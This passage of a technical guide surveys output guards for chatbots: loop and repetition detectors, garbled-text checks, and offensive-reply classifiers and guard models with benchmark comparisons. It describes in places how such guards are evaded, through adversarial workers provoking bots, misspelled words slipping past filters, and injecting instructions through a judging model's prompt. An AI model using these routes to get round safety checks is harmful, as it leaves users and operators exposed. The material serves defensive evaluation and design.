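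2. Slide a window of fixed size along the history, and compute a hash of the text inside it. A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same text, which makes comparison fast.
3. If the hash has come up before, compare the actual text, because two different texts can occasionally have the same hash.
4. Record every position where the chunk occurs.
5. Report a loop when the same chunk has occurred often enough within a short average distance.

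An article on the Chinese site 53AI gives the settings as 100-character chunks, ten occurrences and an average distance of at most 1.5 chunk lengths (150 characters). The comments in Google's code give a looser limit of five chunk lengths, which would be 500 characters with chunks of the same size.

One copy of "I love the beach because", with the space after it, is 25 characters long. If the window moves one character at a time, the tenth copy of the first chunk ends after 9 × 25 + 100 = 325 characters, or 13 copies of the phrase. The rule would not flag the short beach reply, or a legal notice that appears after each of ten long sections, because the notice's copies are too far apart. With a distance limit of 150 characters, the rule would never flag a looping paragraph of 300 characters, but a limit of 500 would let it flag the loop after 2,800 characters.

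Gemini CLI turns this check off inside code blocks because good code is often repetitive, so it misses real loops there. For example, it would miss the diagrams that kept repeating "endif" in the banking system studied by Wang and colleagues if the model wrote them as code blocks. Loop detection is on by default, according to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, and users can switch it off.

A simpler test is to run the reply through a compression program. The program replaces a repeated passage with a reference to the earlier copy, so a looping reply shrinks far more than a normal one. A typical rule acts when the compression ratio, the compressed size divided by the original size, falls below 40%. This test doesn't require choosing an n-gram length, and it also responds to lines that differ by only a word or two.

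Compression checks work badly on short text. The zlib compressor would shrink the 66-character beach reply to roughly 35 bytes, a ratio of about 50%, so the 40% rule would miss it. Two more copies of the phrase would bring the ratio down to about 30%. Valid tables, lists and structured data also compress well, so it makes sense to require a second sign of a loop, as LoopGuard does.

### Repetition that belongs in the reply

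Numbers can also cause false alarms. In *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user of the coding program Cursor describes asking a model to write the internet address 2001:db8::1 in binary, which takes 128 digits, including 98 zeros in a row. Cursor stopped the answer partway and reported that the model was stuck in a repeating pattern. The same happened with two other models. The reply from Cursor called it a false alarm and suggested putting the digits in a code block or splitting them into groups of eight. The user confirmed that the code block worked.

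Whether the groups would help depends on what the rule counts. A rule that splits text at spaces counts the unbroken address as one word and accepts it. In groups of eight, the address becomes sixteen words, and eleven in a row are "00000000". The same trigram then occurs nine times, so the trigram rule from the start of this section rejects the address.

Long tasks can also cause mistakes. In a reply in *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, Cursor acknowledges that loop detection can trigger incorrectly when a model makes many changes.

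None of these rules takes the user's request into account, and the request is what makes "Happy Birthday" acceptable and the beach loop broken. During long tasks, Gemini CLI also has a language model periodically examine the recent conversation and judge whether the work is stuck in a loop, but until March 2026 the program did not give that model the original request. The code change *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026) explains that the model was flagging legitimate work, such as adding a header to many files, as a loop. The model's instructions also used vague phrases like "a decent number of times" and did not tell it to check whether repeated actions applied to different files.

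The change added the user's request and clearer instructions to the judging model's prompt. It also moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and lengthened the default interval between checks from 3 turns to 10. Because the prompt now includes the request, a user could instruct the model to ignore a loop. The developers put tags around the request to separate it from the instructions, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

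Another change to the program, *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback* (aishaneeshah), reduces the harm from a false alarm. At the first detection, the program warns the model about a possible loop and lets it try again. It ends the turn only at the second detection. This seems sensible for any rule that often makes mistakes, although a retry takes time.

For an ordinary chatbot, having another model judge every reply would take a lot of computation. It would take less to run a counting rule first and send only the flagged replies to the judging model, together with the user's request. The model could then approve legitimate repetition, such as the lyrics of "Happy Birthday", but it could not catch loops that the counting rule had missed.

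### Repetition between turns

A chatbot can also repeat what it said in an earlier turn, which a rule that checks each reply alone cannot detect. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. In about a third of the test conversations with the basic version, a later turn partly repeated an earlier one, usually towards the end of the conversation.

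The team added a rule that compares each candidate reply with earlier turns and removes it if the two have a long common subsequence. A common subsequence is a list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, possibly with other words in between. A program finds the longest one by filling in a table. Let *L*(*i*, *j*) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first *i* words of one reply and the first *j* words of the other, with *L* = 0 when either *i* or *j* is 0. Then:

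- if word *i* of the first reply is the same as word *j* of the second, *L*(*i*, *j*) = *L*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 1;
- otherwise, *L*(*i*, *j*) is the larger of *L*(*i* − 1, *j*) and *L*(*i*, *j* − 1).

Meena generated 20 candidates for each turn, so it normally had others to choose from when the rule rejected one. With the rule, its quality score rose from 74% to 79%, compared with 86% for humans. This score averages the share of replies that make sense in context and the share that are also specific to it. Repeated tests of the same model varied by about one percentage point, so the improvement is probably real. The final version also had a classifier that removed potentially sensitive or toxic candidates, which may have contributed a little. Adiwardana and colleagues believed the rule had dealt with most of the repetition, but they don't report how many conversations still contained it.

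They don't say how long a match had to be either, and one of their sample conversations shows why this is hard to decide. When the user asked about visiting Japan, Meena answered, "I'd love to go to Japan too." Three of its later replies are similar:

| Later reply | What the user had just written | Longest common subsequence | Longest unbroken match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd love to go to Paris too." | "how about Paris?" | 6 words | 5 words |
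| "I'd love to go to Japan too." | "are you lying to me?" | 7 words | 7 words |
| "I'd love to go to Japan." | "you're blocking me out! you have to talk to me" | 6 words | 6 words |

The Paris reply answers a new question, although six of its seven words match. The two Japan replies don't address what the user wrote. No threshold on the common subsequence can accept the Paris reply and reject both Japan replies, because the second Japan reply also matches six words. A limit on unbroken matches works better here because it can reject a run of six matching words and accept a run of five. But the same limit would reject "I'd love to go to New Zealand too" after "I'd love to go to New York too".

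The rule is more useful when the repeated part is distinctive. In another conversation, Meena told a joke about a scarecrow that won an award "because he was outstanding in his field", and then gave the same punchline to jokes about a chicken and a mouse. Matching six or seven words is enough to catch these replies, even though each begins differently.

A common subsequence is weaker evidence of repetition in long replies, because two unrelated answers of several hundred words will share many words such as "the", "to" and "and" in the same order. For long replies, it is safer to look for an unbroken match or count shared long n-grams. Any of these tests needs an exception for users who ask the chatbot to repeat something, which is presumably common on a voice device.

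Viola compared meanings instead of words. It used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Viola stored one embedding for each past reply and another for that reply's last sentence, and compared each new candidate with both. The second comparison would help when a bot makes two different remarks but ends both with "Do you like sports?"

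Embeddings can catch a repeat that is worded differently, such as "Japan is somewhere I've always wanted to visit". They probably don't solve the Paris problem, because two short sentences about wanting to visit a place have similar meanings. Cho and colleagues don't publish the similarity threshold or the error rate. They found that when the bot repeated itself, users complained with phrases such as "you just said that". Viola had patterns to recognise these complaints and answer with a template. An operator could also count the complaints to estimate how many repeats the guard misses.

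### Loops that change as they go

Some loops never repeat exactly. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user describes a Google reasoning model that kept checking *n*, then *n* + 1, then *n* + 2, without reaching an answer. The user saw this with limits of both 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, so doubling the limit only prolonged the loop.

Replacing every number with the same symbol before counting repeats would turn "Let's check 41" and "Let's check 42" into identical text. It would also make the lines of a multiplication table identical, so the rule would need a higher threshold or an exception for tables.

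Reworded repetition is harder to detect. On the letter-pairing problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B reworded the same point many times before it began an exact loop. A rule that looks for long exact runs could catch the loop but would miss most of the rewording before it. Matching shorter runs, such as "the word is the two letters", would reveal the problem earlier, but short runs also caused the false alarms in the loosest setting that Pipis and colleagues tried.

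The embedding comparison from Viola could also work inside a single reply, by comparing each new sentence with earlier ones. But it could wrongly flag good replies, because a good explanation often returns to the same point and the steps of a mathematical solution can be very similar in meaning. A judging model that is given the question is more likely to detect whether the reply is making progress, but it can still misclassify steady work as a loop, as happened with Gemini CLI.

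### Broken text that does not repeat

Measuring the share of letters in a reply catches some garbled text. Before training Meena, Adiwardana and colleagues discarded messages in which letters made up less than 70% of the characters. An operator could apply the same test to replies, but a 70% limit would reject some valid ones. If spaces and punctuation count as characters, letters make up 71% of "I'd love to go to Japan too." but only 44% of "The answer is 7 × 8 = 56." The limit should be lower for a chatbot that answers mathematical questions, and the guard should skip code.

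A rule that flags even one character from an unexpected script would have caught the Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's English answers. A limit on their share would probably have missed them, because one Thai character in a 2,000-character answer is only 0.05% of the text. However, rejecting every answer with an unexpected character would block a correct answer to "How do I write 'thank you' in Japanese?" A reasonable compromise is to allow a script if the user has used it or named a language written in it. Rules based on script cannot detect French words in an English answer, because both languages use the same alphabet.

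A dictionary check can find strings that are not words, but it will also flag names, slang and technical terms. It cannot catch real words in a senseless order, which ChatGPT produced during the 2024 incident. For this, a guard can use a language model to measure how probable the text is. This model should be different from the one that wrote the reply, because a fault that distorts the original model's probabilities could lead it to assign nonsense a high probability.

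Low probability is also a poor sign of bad text in conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues scored replies to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" by log probability adjusted for length, where scores closer to zero mean more probable text. The clumsy reply "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." scored −2.66, while ten more varied replies scored between −12.98 and −17.90. A guard that rejected the least probable text would have removed the varied replies first. Loops are even more probable once they have started, so a guard that uses this test to help catch garbled text still needs a separate rule for repetition.

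Truncation is easier to detect. The software that runs a model normally records whether generation stopped because the model produced an end marker or because the reply reached the length limit. In the Gemini 3 Flash report, the software recorded that the model had reached the limit, but the user still saw the unfinished reasoning as the final answer because it lacked the label that marks text as reasoning. A guard that checked the stop reason could have withheld it. If the connection fails, there may be no stop reason, which is also a warning sign. Checking for a full stop at the end is much less reliable, since lists, code and web addresses often end without one.

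A broken reply can also damage later turns. In *Gemini sometimes breaks down, writes spam text and can no longer recover* (Maqwr), a user describes a conversation in which the model began writing spam and did not recover. The suggested workaround was to start a new conversation. When a guard blocks a broken reply, the operator should also remove it from the conversation history so that the model doesn't use it as context for the next reply.

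### Claims to a human life

Some replies are fluent but make no sense coming from a chatbot. When a user asked Meena where it had heard a joke, it answered, "I was at the mall and I heard it in the food court." The user replied, "wow, i didn't know you could walk!" Meena had learned from conversations between people, for whom such an answer would make sense.

Viola uses an intent classifier, a program that sorts sentences by what the speaker is trying to do, to catch replies that describe human actions or possessions, such as buying groceries. The team added a category for these replies and gave the classifier example sentences to learn from. The classifier first looks for a direct match with patterns learned from the examples. If it finds none, it uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to estimate the category from the words. Viola drops any candidate reply in this category.

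This approach makes it easy to add new examples, but Cho and colleagues found that adding or removing punctuation could change the classifier's result. Their sample conversation also contains claims close to the ones they wanted to remove. BlenderBot said it had always wanted to go to Las Vegas, and a template for discussing films began, "ive been watching a lot of movies lately". The team may have accepted these lines because it wanted Viola to have a consistent and interesting personality. A designer has to decide whether a chatbot can have wishes and favourite films before writing a rule about what it cannot claim.

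The filter would also make mistakes when the user asks for a first-person story, or for help writing a message such as "I just got back from the shops, do you need anything?" In both cases, the words describe a person's life without making any claim about the chatbot, but only the user's request shows this.

### Choosing a set of rules

Most of these rules are fast enough to run on every reply, but their false alarms add up. If five rules each wrongly flag one acceptable reply in a thousand, together they can block up to five in a thousand. For a general chatbot, a reasonable starting set is a count of repetitions in the most recent text, a comparison with earlier turns and a check of the stop reason. The other rules are worth adding once an operator finds that its chatbot makes the mistakes they catch.

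| Rule | What it catches | Typical false alarms | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigram count or repeat share | Loops in short replies | Songs, chants, grouped digits | Paraphrased loops; for the share, a loop at the end of a long reply |
| Same 30 tokens at least 20 times | Exact loops in very long answers | Long text the user wants repeated many times | Short replies, paraphrased loops, loops with very long spans |
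| Hashed chunks close together | Exact loops in long text | Repetitive lists and data | Paraphrased loops, changing numbers, loops inside code blocks |
| Compression ratio | Exact loops and lines that differ slightly | Tables, lists, structured data | Short loops, thoroughly reworded loops |
| Common subsequence between turns | Replies that reuse earlier wording | A similar answer to a new question, a requested repeat | Paraphrased repeats |
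| Sentence embeddings | Repeats in similar or new words | Similar answers about different things | Repeated points inside otherwise different replies |
| Judging model | Exact and paraphrased loops, lack of progress | Long batch work, especially without the user's request | Loops that begin between checks |
| Share of letters or count by script | Symbols and unexpected alphabets | Mathematics, code, translations | Real words in a senseless order, wrong language in the same script |
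| Probability under another model | Garbled word sequences | Unusual but good replies | Loops and bland text |
| Stop reason | Replies cut off at the length limit | Replies that are complete enough to use | Replies that the model itself ends too early |
| Human-claims filter | Invented errands, meals and travel | Stories and messages written for the user | Claims unlike the training examples |

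## Defining an offensive reply and training a classifier to recognise it

A classifier can learn from labelled examples to recognise an insult such as "People that age should stay indoors, where they can't hurt anyone", but the labellers need a written policy, or each will apply a different standard. The policy has to specify which kinds of content count as offensive, how severe they must be, whom they target and what the chatbot is for.

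Severity is difficult to put into words. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) instead asked workers to estimate how much of the population would consider a reply unsafe: almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half, or at least half. The team trained its classifier only on the labels "safe" and "unsafe", but another developer could use the estimates to build a stricter or more lenient guard.

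Whether a reply is offensive also depends on its target. The same team defined a personal attack as rude remarks, insults or threats aimed at an individual. Read literally, this definition could cover Viola's remark that Ronaldo is "not very good", so a socialbot that talks about football needs an exception for ordinary criticism of public figures.

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shieldstral* that text suited to a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental health platform. Viola's setting, the Alexa Prize, did not allow socialbots to give medical, financial or legal advice and required them to refer the user to a better source, such as a human expert. Cho and colleagues enforced this rule with templates that answered requests for such advice, rather than with the offensiveness classifier.

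### An early category list and a current one

The 2021 list has four categories. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used thirteen to label the training data for a guard model. The table matches the two sets of categories as closely as possible.

| 2021 list | Nearest categories in the 2026 list |
|---|---|
| Hate speech: attacks or demeans a group | Hate speech and discrimination |
| Personal attack: rude remarks, insults or threats against an individual | Harassment and bullying; violence and incitement |
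| Profanity: swearing, sexual remarks, mild pejoratives such as "stupid" | Sexual content and exploitation, in part |
| Other offensiveness | None |
| None | Unqualified professional advice; false or misleading information; fraud; help with planning crimes; drugs; illegal weapons; breaches of privacy or copyright; encouragement of suicide or self-harm |

Suppose a user asks whether to keep taking blood pressure tablets, and the chatbot replies, "If you feel fine, you can stop. Your body will tell you if something is wrong." The reply contains no insults or swearing, so an annotator using the 2021 list would probably mark it safe. Under the 2026 list, it is unqualified professional advice. Conversely, "Damn, that's a great film!" counts as profanity under the 2021 list but fits no category in the 2026 list.

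Current lists also differ from one another. *TRACE* (2026) describes ShieldGemma, a Google guard with four categories: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision has thirteen, and the definitions in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) include defamation and "specialized advice", the second of which would cover the blood pressure reply.

A policy for replies also has to define what is acceptable near each kind of harm. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories, and 17 of the policies describe harmless content. It treats a request for arson techniques as harmful, but a reply that explains how investigators examine a fire as safe. The annotator judges what the reply contains, whatever the user asked for, so a reply that begins by refusing and then gives the instructions is unsafe.

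### Word lists

The simplest classifier checks whether a reply contains any word on a banned list. It is fast and needs no training, and anyone can see why it blocked a reply. But it also blocks replies that use a listed word harmlessly, and it misses offensive replies made of ordinary words.

Word lists can miss most offensive replies. Xu and colleagues had several chatbots reply to conversations from Reddit. For DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit threads, a word list matched 0.1% of the replies, while an early trained classifier flagged 21.4%. Some of the classifier's flags were presumably false alarms, but even if only one in ten was correct, the word list missed more than 90% of the offensive replies.

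Misspelling also defeats word lists. *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform* (Song, Hong and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,254,261 pairs of messages from SimSimi, a commercial chatbot whose users deliberately misspelled words to get past filters. This matters for replies too, because chatbots of that period often copied the user's wording. Song and colleagues trained a detector with random parts of the text hidden, which should make it less dependent on any single word. It outperformed existing detectors and was better at handling users' attempts to evade filters.

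### Classifiers trained on comments

A comment classifier learns from online comments that annotators have labelled. A common source is a set of about 150,000 Wikipedia comments, collected to identify personal attacks. Developers usually start with a model that has learned general patterns of language by guessing hidden words, then adjust it until its scores match the labels. The classifier takes a single piece of text and returns a score between 0 and 1, or several scores for different kinds of toxicity.

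Viola's team first used the offensiveness classifier that Amazon supplied to competitors. It wrongly flagged "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart" and "justin you". Such mistakes could make Viola express discomfort at a user's harmless story about a video game. The team switched to Detoxify, an open-source classifier built on the language model BERT and trained on comments from a 2018 competition on the data science site Kaggle. Detoxify was more accurate on the team's internal test set, though Cho and colleagues don't publish the figures.

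Detoxify does badly on current tests of chatbot replies. Choi and colleagues ran it on five public sets, where its F1 averaged 15.3 out of 100, compared with 78.8 for WildGuard, a guard built on a language model. However, much of the harmful material in these sets is politely written help with dangerous or illegal activities, which a classifier trained to spot abusive comments is unlikely to flag. On user messages from OpenAI's moderation research, Detoxify scored 68.4 and WildGuard 72.0. A comment classifier may therefore be reasonable for a socialbot whose main risk is crude language, but it would not stop the advice about blood pressure tablets.

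### Classifiers trained on dialogue

People write differently in conversation than in comments on a Wikipedia page. The classifiers that Xu and colleagues tested in 2020 were therefore also trained on 8,000 offensive messages that an earlier Facebook project had collected for dialogue, and on 16,000 more from a procedure called "build it, break it, fix it". In this procedure, developers train a classifier, workers write messages that fool it, and the developers add those messages to the training data and retrain it.

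A classifier trained only on the Wikipedia comments scored 83.3 on other Wikipedia comments and 0.0 on the messages written to fool a classifier. The zero is partly due to how the workers chose the messages, but it shows that a classifier can do well on ordinary comments and still fail on messages like these. The best new classifier, trained on all three kinds of data, scored 85.9 on the same messages.

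All of this text still came from people, so the classifiers were trained without examples of chatbots' own mistakes, such as agreeing with a hateful remark.

### Collecting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue

To get such examples, Xu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to chat naturally with chatbots while trying to get them to say something offensive. Each conversation had 14 turns, starting with the worker, who rated each of the bot's replies on the four-step scale of how many people would consider it unsafe. The bots included several versions of BlenderBot (some with safety classifiers attached), DialoGPT, and a model steered towards hostility.

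The team revised the instructions, telling workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity. This roughly doubled the odds that a worker would rate a bot's reply unsafe, and reduced the odds of an unsafe message from the worker by about 30%. In ratings by people who read the conversations afterwards, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by only about 21%. Workers also improved with practice, and those who were good at provoking the bots tended to return for more conversations.

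Offensive messages were still the more effective method. Bots replied offensively to about a third of them, compared with 12.9% of safe messages.

At least three other workers then labelled every message using the four categories. They first had to pass a test, and the team removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 70%. A bot's reply counted as unsafe if either of these was true:

- the worker who had provoked it estimated that at least half the population would consider it unsafe;
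- at least half of all the people who rated it marked it unsafe, where any estimate above "nearly 0%" from the original worker counted as an unsafe vote.

This rule leans towards "unsafe". Suppose the original worker thinks fewer than 10% of people would object, one later rater marks the reply unsafe and two mark it safe. The vote is tied at two each, so the reply counts as unsafe. If the original worker thinks at least half of people would object, the reply is unsafe even if all three later raters disagree. Xu and colleagues gave this worker extra weight because people tend to follow a conversation more closely when they take part in it.

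The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.53 for the choice between safe and unsafe and 0.41 for the choice of category. Other studies of offensive language report similar figures. All the annotators were English speakers in the United States.

The dataset has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. The training set has 5,080 conversations, the validation set has 513 and the test set has 191.

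### What the new data improved

The older classifiers did poorly on the new test. The figures are F1 for detecting unsafe messages.

| Parameters | Training data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 million | Comments and earlier dialogue data | 61.0 |
| 311 million | The same | 60.7 |
| 311 million | The same, plus conversations labelled automatically by an earlier classifier | 61.5 |
| 311 million | Comments, earlier dialogue data and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, one message at a time | 78.3 |
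| 311 million | The same, with the preceding messages | 80.8 |

Neither a larger model nor much more automatically labelled data helped. Among classifiers of the same size, adding the new conversations one message at a time raised F1 by 17.6 points. Including the preceding messages added another 2.5, but scores fell by 1.5 to 2 points on each of the three older tests.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the adversarial collection was the most important factor. That may be right, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect, because the new training data also shared the test data's bots, workers and labelling rule. To separate these effects, the team would have needed ordinary conversations with the same bots, labelled in the same way. The safer conclusion is that a classifier for chatbot replies should be trained on conversations with chatbots, preferably including the one it will guard.

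The small gain from context is an average over all messages. A reader can probably judge most of them without context, but needs it for replies like "I agree with you!"

Context helps only if the classifier receives about as much of it in use as it did in training. The team varied the number of messages on the set used for adjustments, counting the one to be judged:

| Messages in training | F1 with 1 message | F1 with 2 | F1 with 4 | F1 with 6 |
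|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.6 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 68.3 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| 4 | 67.9 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 79.5 |
| 6 | 68.7 | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 |

A classifier trained on single messages performs worse when a developer passes it the whole conversation. Training on four messages worked well for inputs of two to six messages.

### Language models as guards

Most new guards are language models. A developer can give a general-purpose model the policy and the conversation and ask for a verdict, but developers more often train a smaller model for the task. The input is usually the user's message and the reply, but the output varies. PolyGuard reports whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal, and names the category of any harm. YuFeng-XGuard, from Alibaba, can also explain its judgement.

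Many of these models learn one fixed list of categories, and changing the policy means training them again. Shieldstral, a model with 3 billion parameters, instead takes the policy as part of its input. An instruction sets how strict to be, a yes-or-no question names the kind of content to look for, and a third field contains the reply, with or without the user's message. The model computes raw scores for "yes" and "no" as its next token, and the software converts them into a single number:

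*s* = e<sup>*z*<sub>yes</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*z*<sub>yes</sub></sup> + e<sup>*z*<sub>no</sub></sup>)

If "yes" has a raw score of 2.1 and "no" has 1.0, *s* is 0.75, which is above the default threshold of 0.5. If an operator asks "Does this reply insult anyone?" about the blood pressure reply, the score should be low. If the operator asks "Does this reply give unqualified medical advice?", it should be high. The operator can therefore use the same guard to apply either the 2021 list or the 2026 list.

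Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million examples. Most came from public sets with conflicting categories, which the team rewrote as questions about particular kinds of content. Another 4.4 million came from a language model that rewrote safe texts as unsafe ones. The team paired each rewritten text with a question it matched and a closely related question it did not. In the team's test data, for instance, a description of a kidnapping gets a "no" when the question is about physical violence. These pairs teach the model to answer the specific question asked, but as a result the guard can pass harmful content that the operator has not asked about.

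To test this flexibility, the team wrote categories that differed from those in training. Shieldstral scored 91.3, and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 94.1. The OpenAI model takes longer because it writes out its reasoning before answering. Language models generated and checked the test examples. A company's policy is also likely to be less tidy than these categories.

Reasoning seems to add little when the policy is fixed. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model that outputs only a label. It averaged 79.7 on text replies, higher than two versions of a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons before giving a label. The reasoning guards scored slightly higher on three of the smaller test sets.

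### A guard that judged the question

HaloGuard 2.0 has only 0.8 billion parameters and scores a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. Its developers, Lenin and colleagues, found that the first version based its scores mostly on the prompt rather than the reply. They tested it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, and it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Almost 98% of the harmful replies in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the model could do well using the prompt alone. A guard that works this way would flag a polite refusal if the user's request was harmful.

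The first attempt at a repair, relabelling 19,033 borderline replies as safe, halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe. The team then added pairs of safe and harmful replies to the same prompts, with one model writing the safe replies and another the harmful ones. Accuracy on the pairs rose to 88%, but average F1 on public tests rose by only 0.16. The guard had probably learned, in part, to recognise which model had written the reply.

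In the final corrective set, one model wrote both members of each pair, with similar vocabulary and length. The set has 106,043 replies and also covers innocent uses of alarming words, such as "shoot" in photography or "kill the lights". Misreading these is the same kind of mistake as the one about Mario Kart. The released guard averages the parameters of the original model and a copy trained on the corrections. Its average F1 on six English test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and its false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912.

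### Scores in late 2026

The table gives the F1 scores of six guards at classifying replies in those test sets. HarmBench contains replies to requests for harmful help. SafeRLHF and BeaverTails contain questions and answers that people labelled for safety. XSTest contains replies to prompts that sound dangerous, many of which are harmless. Aegis 2.0 follows Nvidia's list of categories, and WildGuardTest mixes ordinary conversations with attempts to trick the model.

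| Guard | Parameters | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 96.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 86.1 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 87.0 | 62.0 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 87.2 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
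| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 billion | 88.2 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 93.8 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 63.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

Small guards now match much larger ones on average, so checking every reply takes less computation. HaloGuard 2.0's narrow lead calls for some caution, because its developers chose its thresholds on these same six sets and used its errors on them to decide which corrective examples to write. They kept the test examples out of the training data. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each set and tested on the other, the guard scored 83.3. That check does not cover the corrective examples, so the guard may do less well on text from elsewhere.

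The averages also don't distinguish missed harmful replies from false alarms. HaloGuard 2.0 misses 30% of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest and raises false alarms on 5% of the safe ones. On Aegis 2.0, it misses 8% and raises false alarms on 27%.

### Why one guard scores 42.5 and 88.9

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) lists published F1 scores for Llama Guard 4 of 88.9 on the XSTest replies and 42.5 on SafeRLHF. The share of harmful replies in each set does not explain the gap. A higher share normally makes a high F1 easier to get, but Llama Guard 4 scores lower on SafeRLHF, where 55.2% of the replies are harmful, than on XSTest, where 17.5% are.

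Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 42.5 on SafeRLHF. That implies a recall of 27% if it never raised a false alarm, or 35% if its flags were no better than random. Either way, it passes about two-thirds of what the SafeRLHF annotators considered harmful. The most likely explanation is that its policy is narrower than theirs, although wrong labels and difficult examples may also contribute.

Qwen3Guard's scores also depend on what counts as unsafe. The classifier, from Alibaba, has a "controversial" label that an operator can count as unsafe or safe. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, counting it as unsafe instead of safe raises the score on SafeRLHF from 64.2 to 70.5 and lowers the score on XSTest from 93.7 to 92.1.

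Guards also tend to do well on test sets from their own makers. Among the guards that Lenin and colleagues compared, WildGuard scored highest on the XSTest replies, which its own team labelled, and Nvidia's NemoGuard scored highest on the company's own Aegis 2.0. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, BeaverDam scored highest on BeaverTails, the set it was published with, but its score fell from 89.9 there to 58.4 on HarmBench.

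Some of the errors that lower these scores may not be real errors. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 mistakes by an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0 and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the test sets and 18.1% to a difference in policy, with some overlap. These shares may be too high because the team was judging its own model against its own policy, but such disagreement is unavoidable when six test sets define harm differently.

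A single F1 figure can also be misleading. A guard that flagged every reply in SafeRLHF would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 55.2%, giving an F1 of 71.1, which is higher than that of every guard in the table except HaloGuard 2.0. An operator choosing a guard should first read its category list, then give most weight to the test sets whose policy is closest to the product's own.

### Languages other than English

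PolyGuardPrompts is a version of WildGuardTest in 17 languages, so comparing a guard's scores on the two sets gives a rough idea of how much worse it performs outside English.

| Guard | WildGuardTest, English | PolyGuardPrompts, 17 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion | 78.9 | 77.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 77.9 | 74.1 |
| NemoGuard | 77.5 | 69.5 |
| WildGuard | 75.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 53.4 |

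PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, built for many languages, lose 4 points or less, while WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 lose 12 or 13. A good English score alone therefore doesn't justify using a guard in another language.

A multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 has the highest reported score on PolyGuardPrompts, 83.1. No guard in the English comparison scored that high on WildGuardTest itself. HaloGuard's developers trained this version on about a million conversations collected by the makers of PolyGuardPrompts and again used its test errors to write corrections, so part of the advantage may be specific to this set.

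PolyGuardPrompts uses the same conversations in every language, so it also provides little information about insults that exist in only one of them. Annotators who know the language and the culture would have to supply those examples. The problem also arises within English. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that several hate-speech datasets link features of African American English with toxicity, and a classifier trained on such data can learn to flag the dialect.

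### Medicine, finance and law

Technical terms can conceal a harmful request. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the stated value of an asset to allow for risk, so someone who asks how to hide large haircuts may be planning to mislead investors. To build a test around such terms, Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 of them from Wikipedia, had a language model write harmful questions about them, and had other models write answers and refusals. Three more models labelled the results, and the team kept an example only if at least two agreed on the exact category. The test has 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law. Team members with banking experience checked the financial examples, but no doctors or lawyers checked the rest.

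Detoxify scored 0.6 on the replies, ShieldGemma 9.3, WildGuard 77.4 and Llama Guard 3 84.2. ExpGuard, the team's own guard, scored 92.7. The category lists probably explain some of the lowest results. ShieldGemma, whose four categories don't mention fraud or professional advice, scored only 1.3 on the financial replies.

Some of the labels are debatable. The harmful examples include a reply that explains how to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds, although Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of betting isn't always illegal. A company's lawyers might reasonably classify the reply differently.

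The specialised training data mattered much more for questions than for replies. When the team trained ExpGuard without it, the score on questions fell from 93.3 to 85.3, but the score on replies fell only from 92.7 to 92.0. This may be because a harmful answer has to spell out what the question left implicit. An output guard for a chatbot that discusses health or money may therefore need specialist vocabulary less than it needs a policy that covers bad advice.

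## Setting the threshold and choosing the replacement reply

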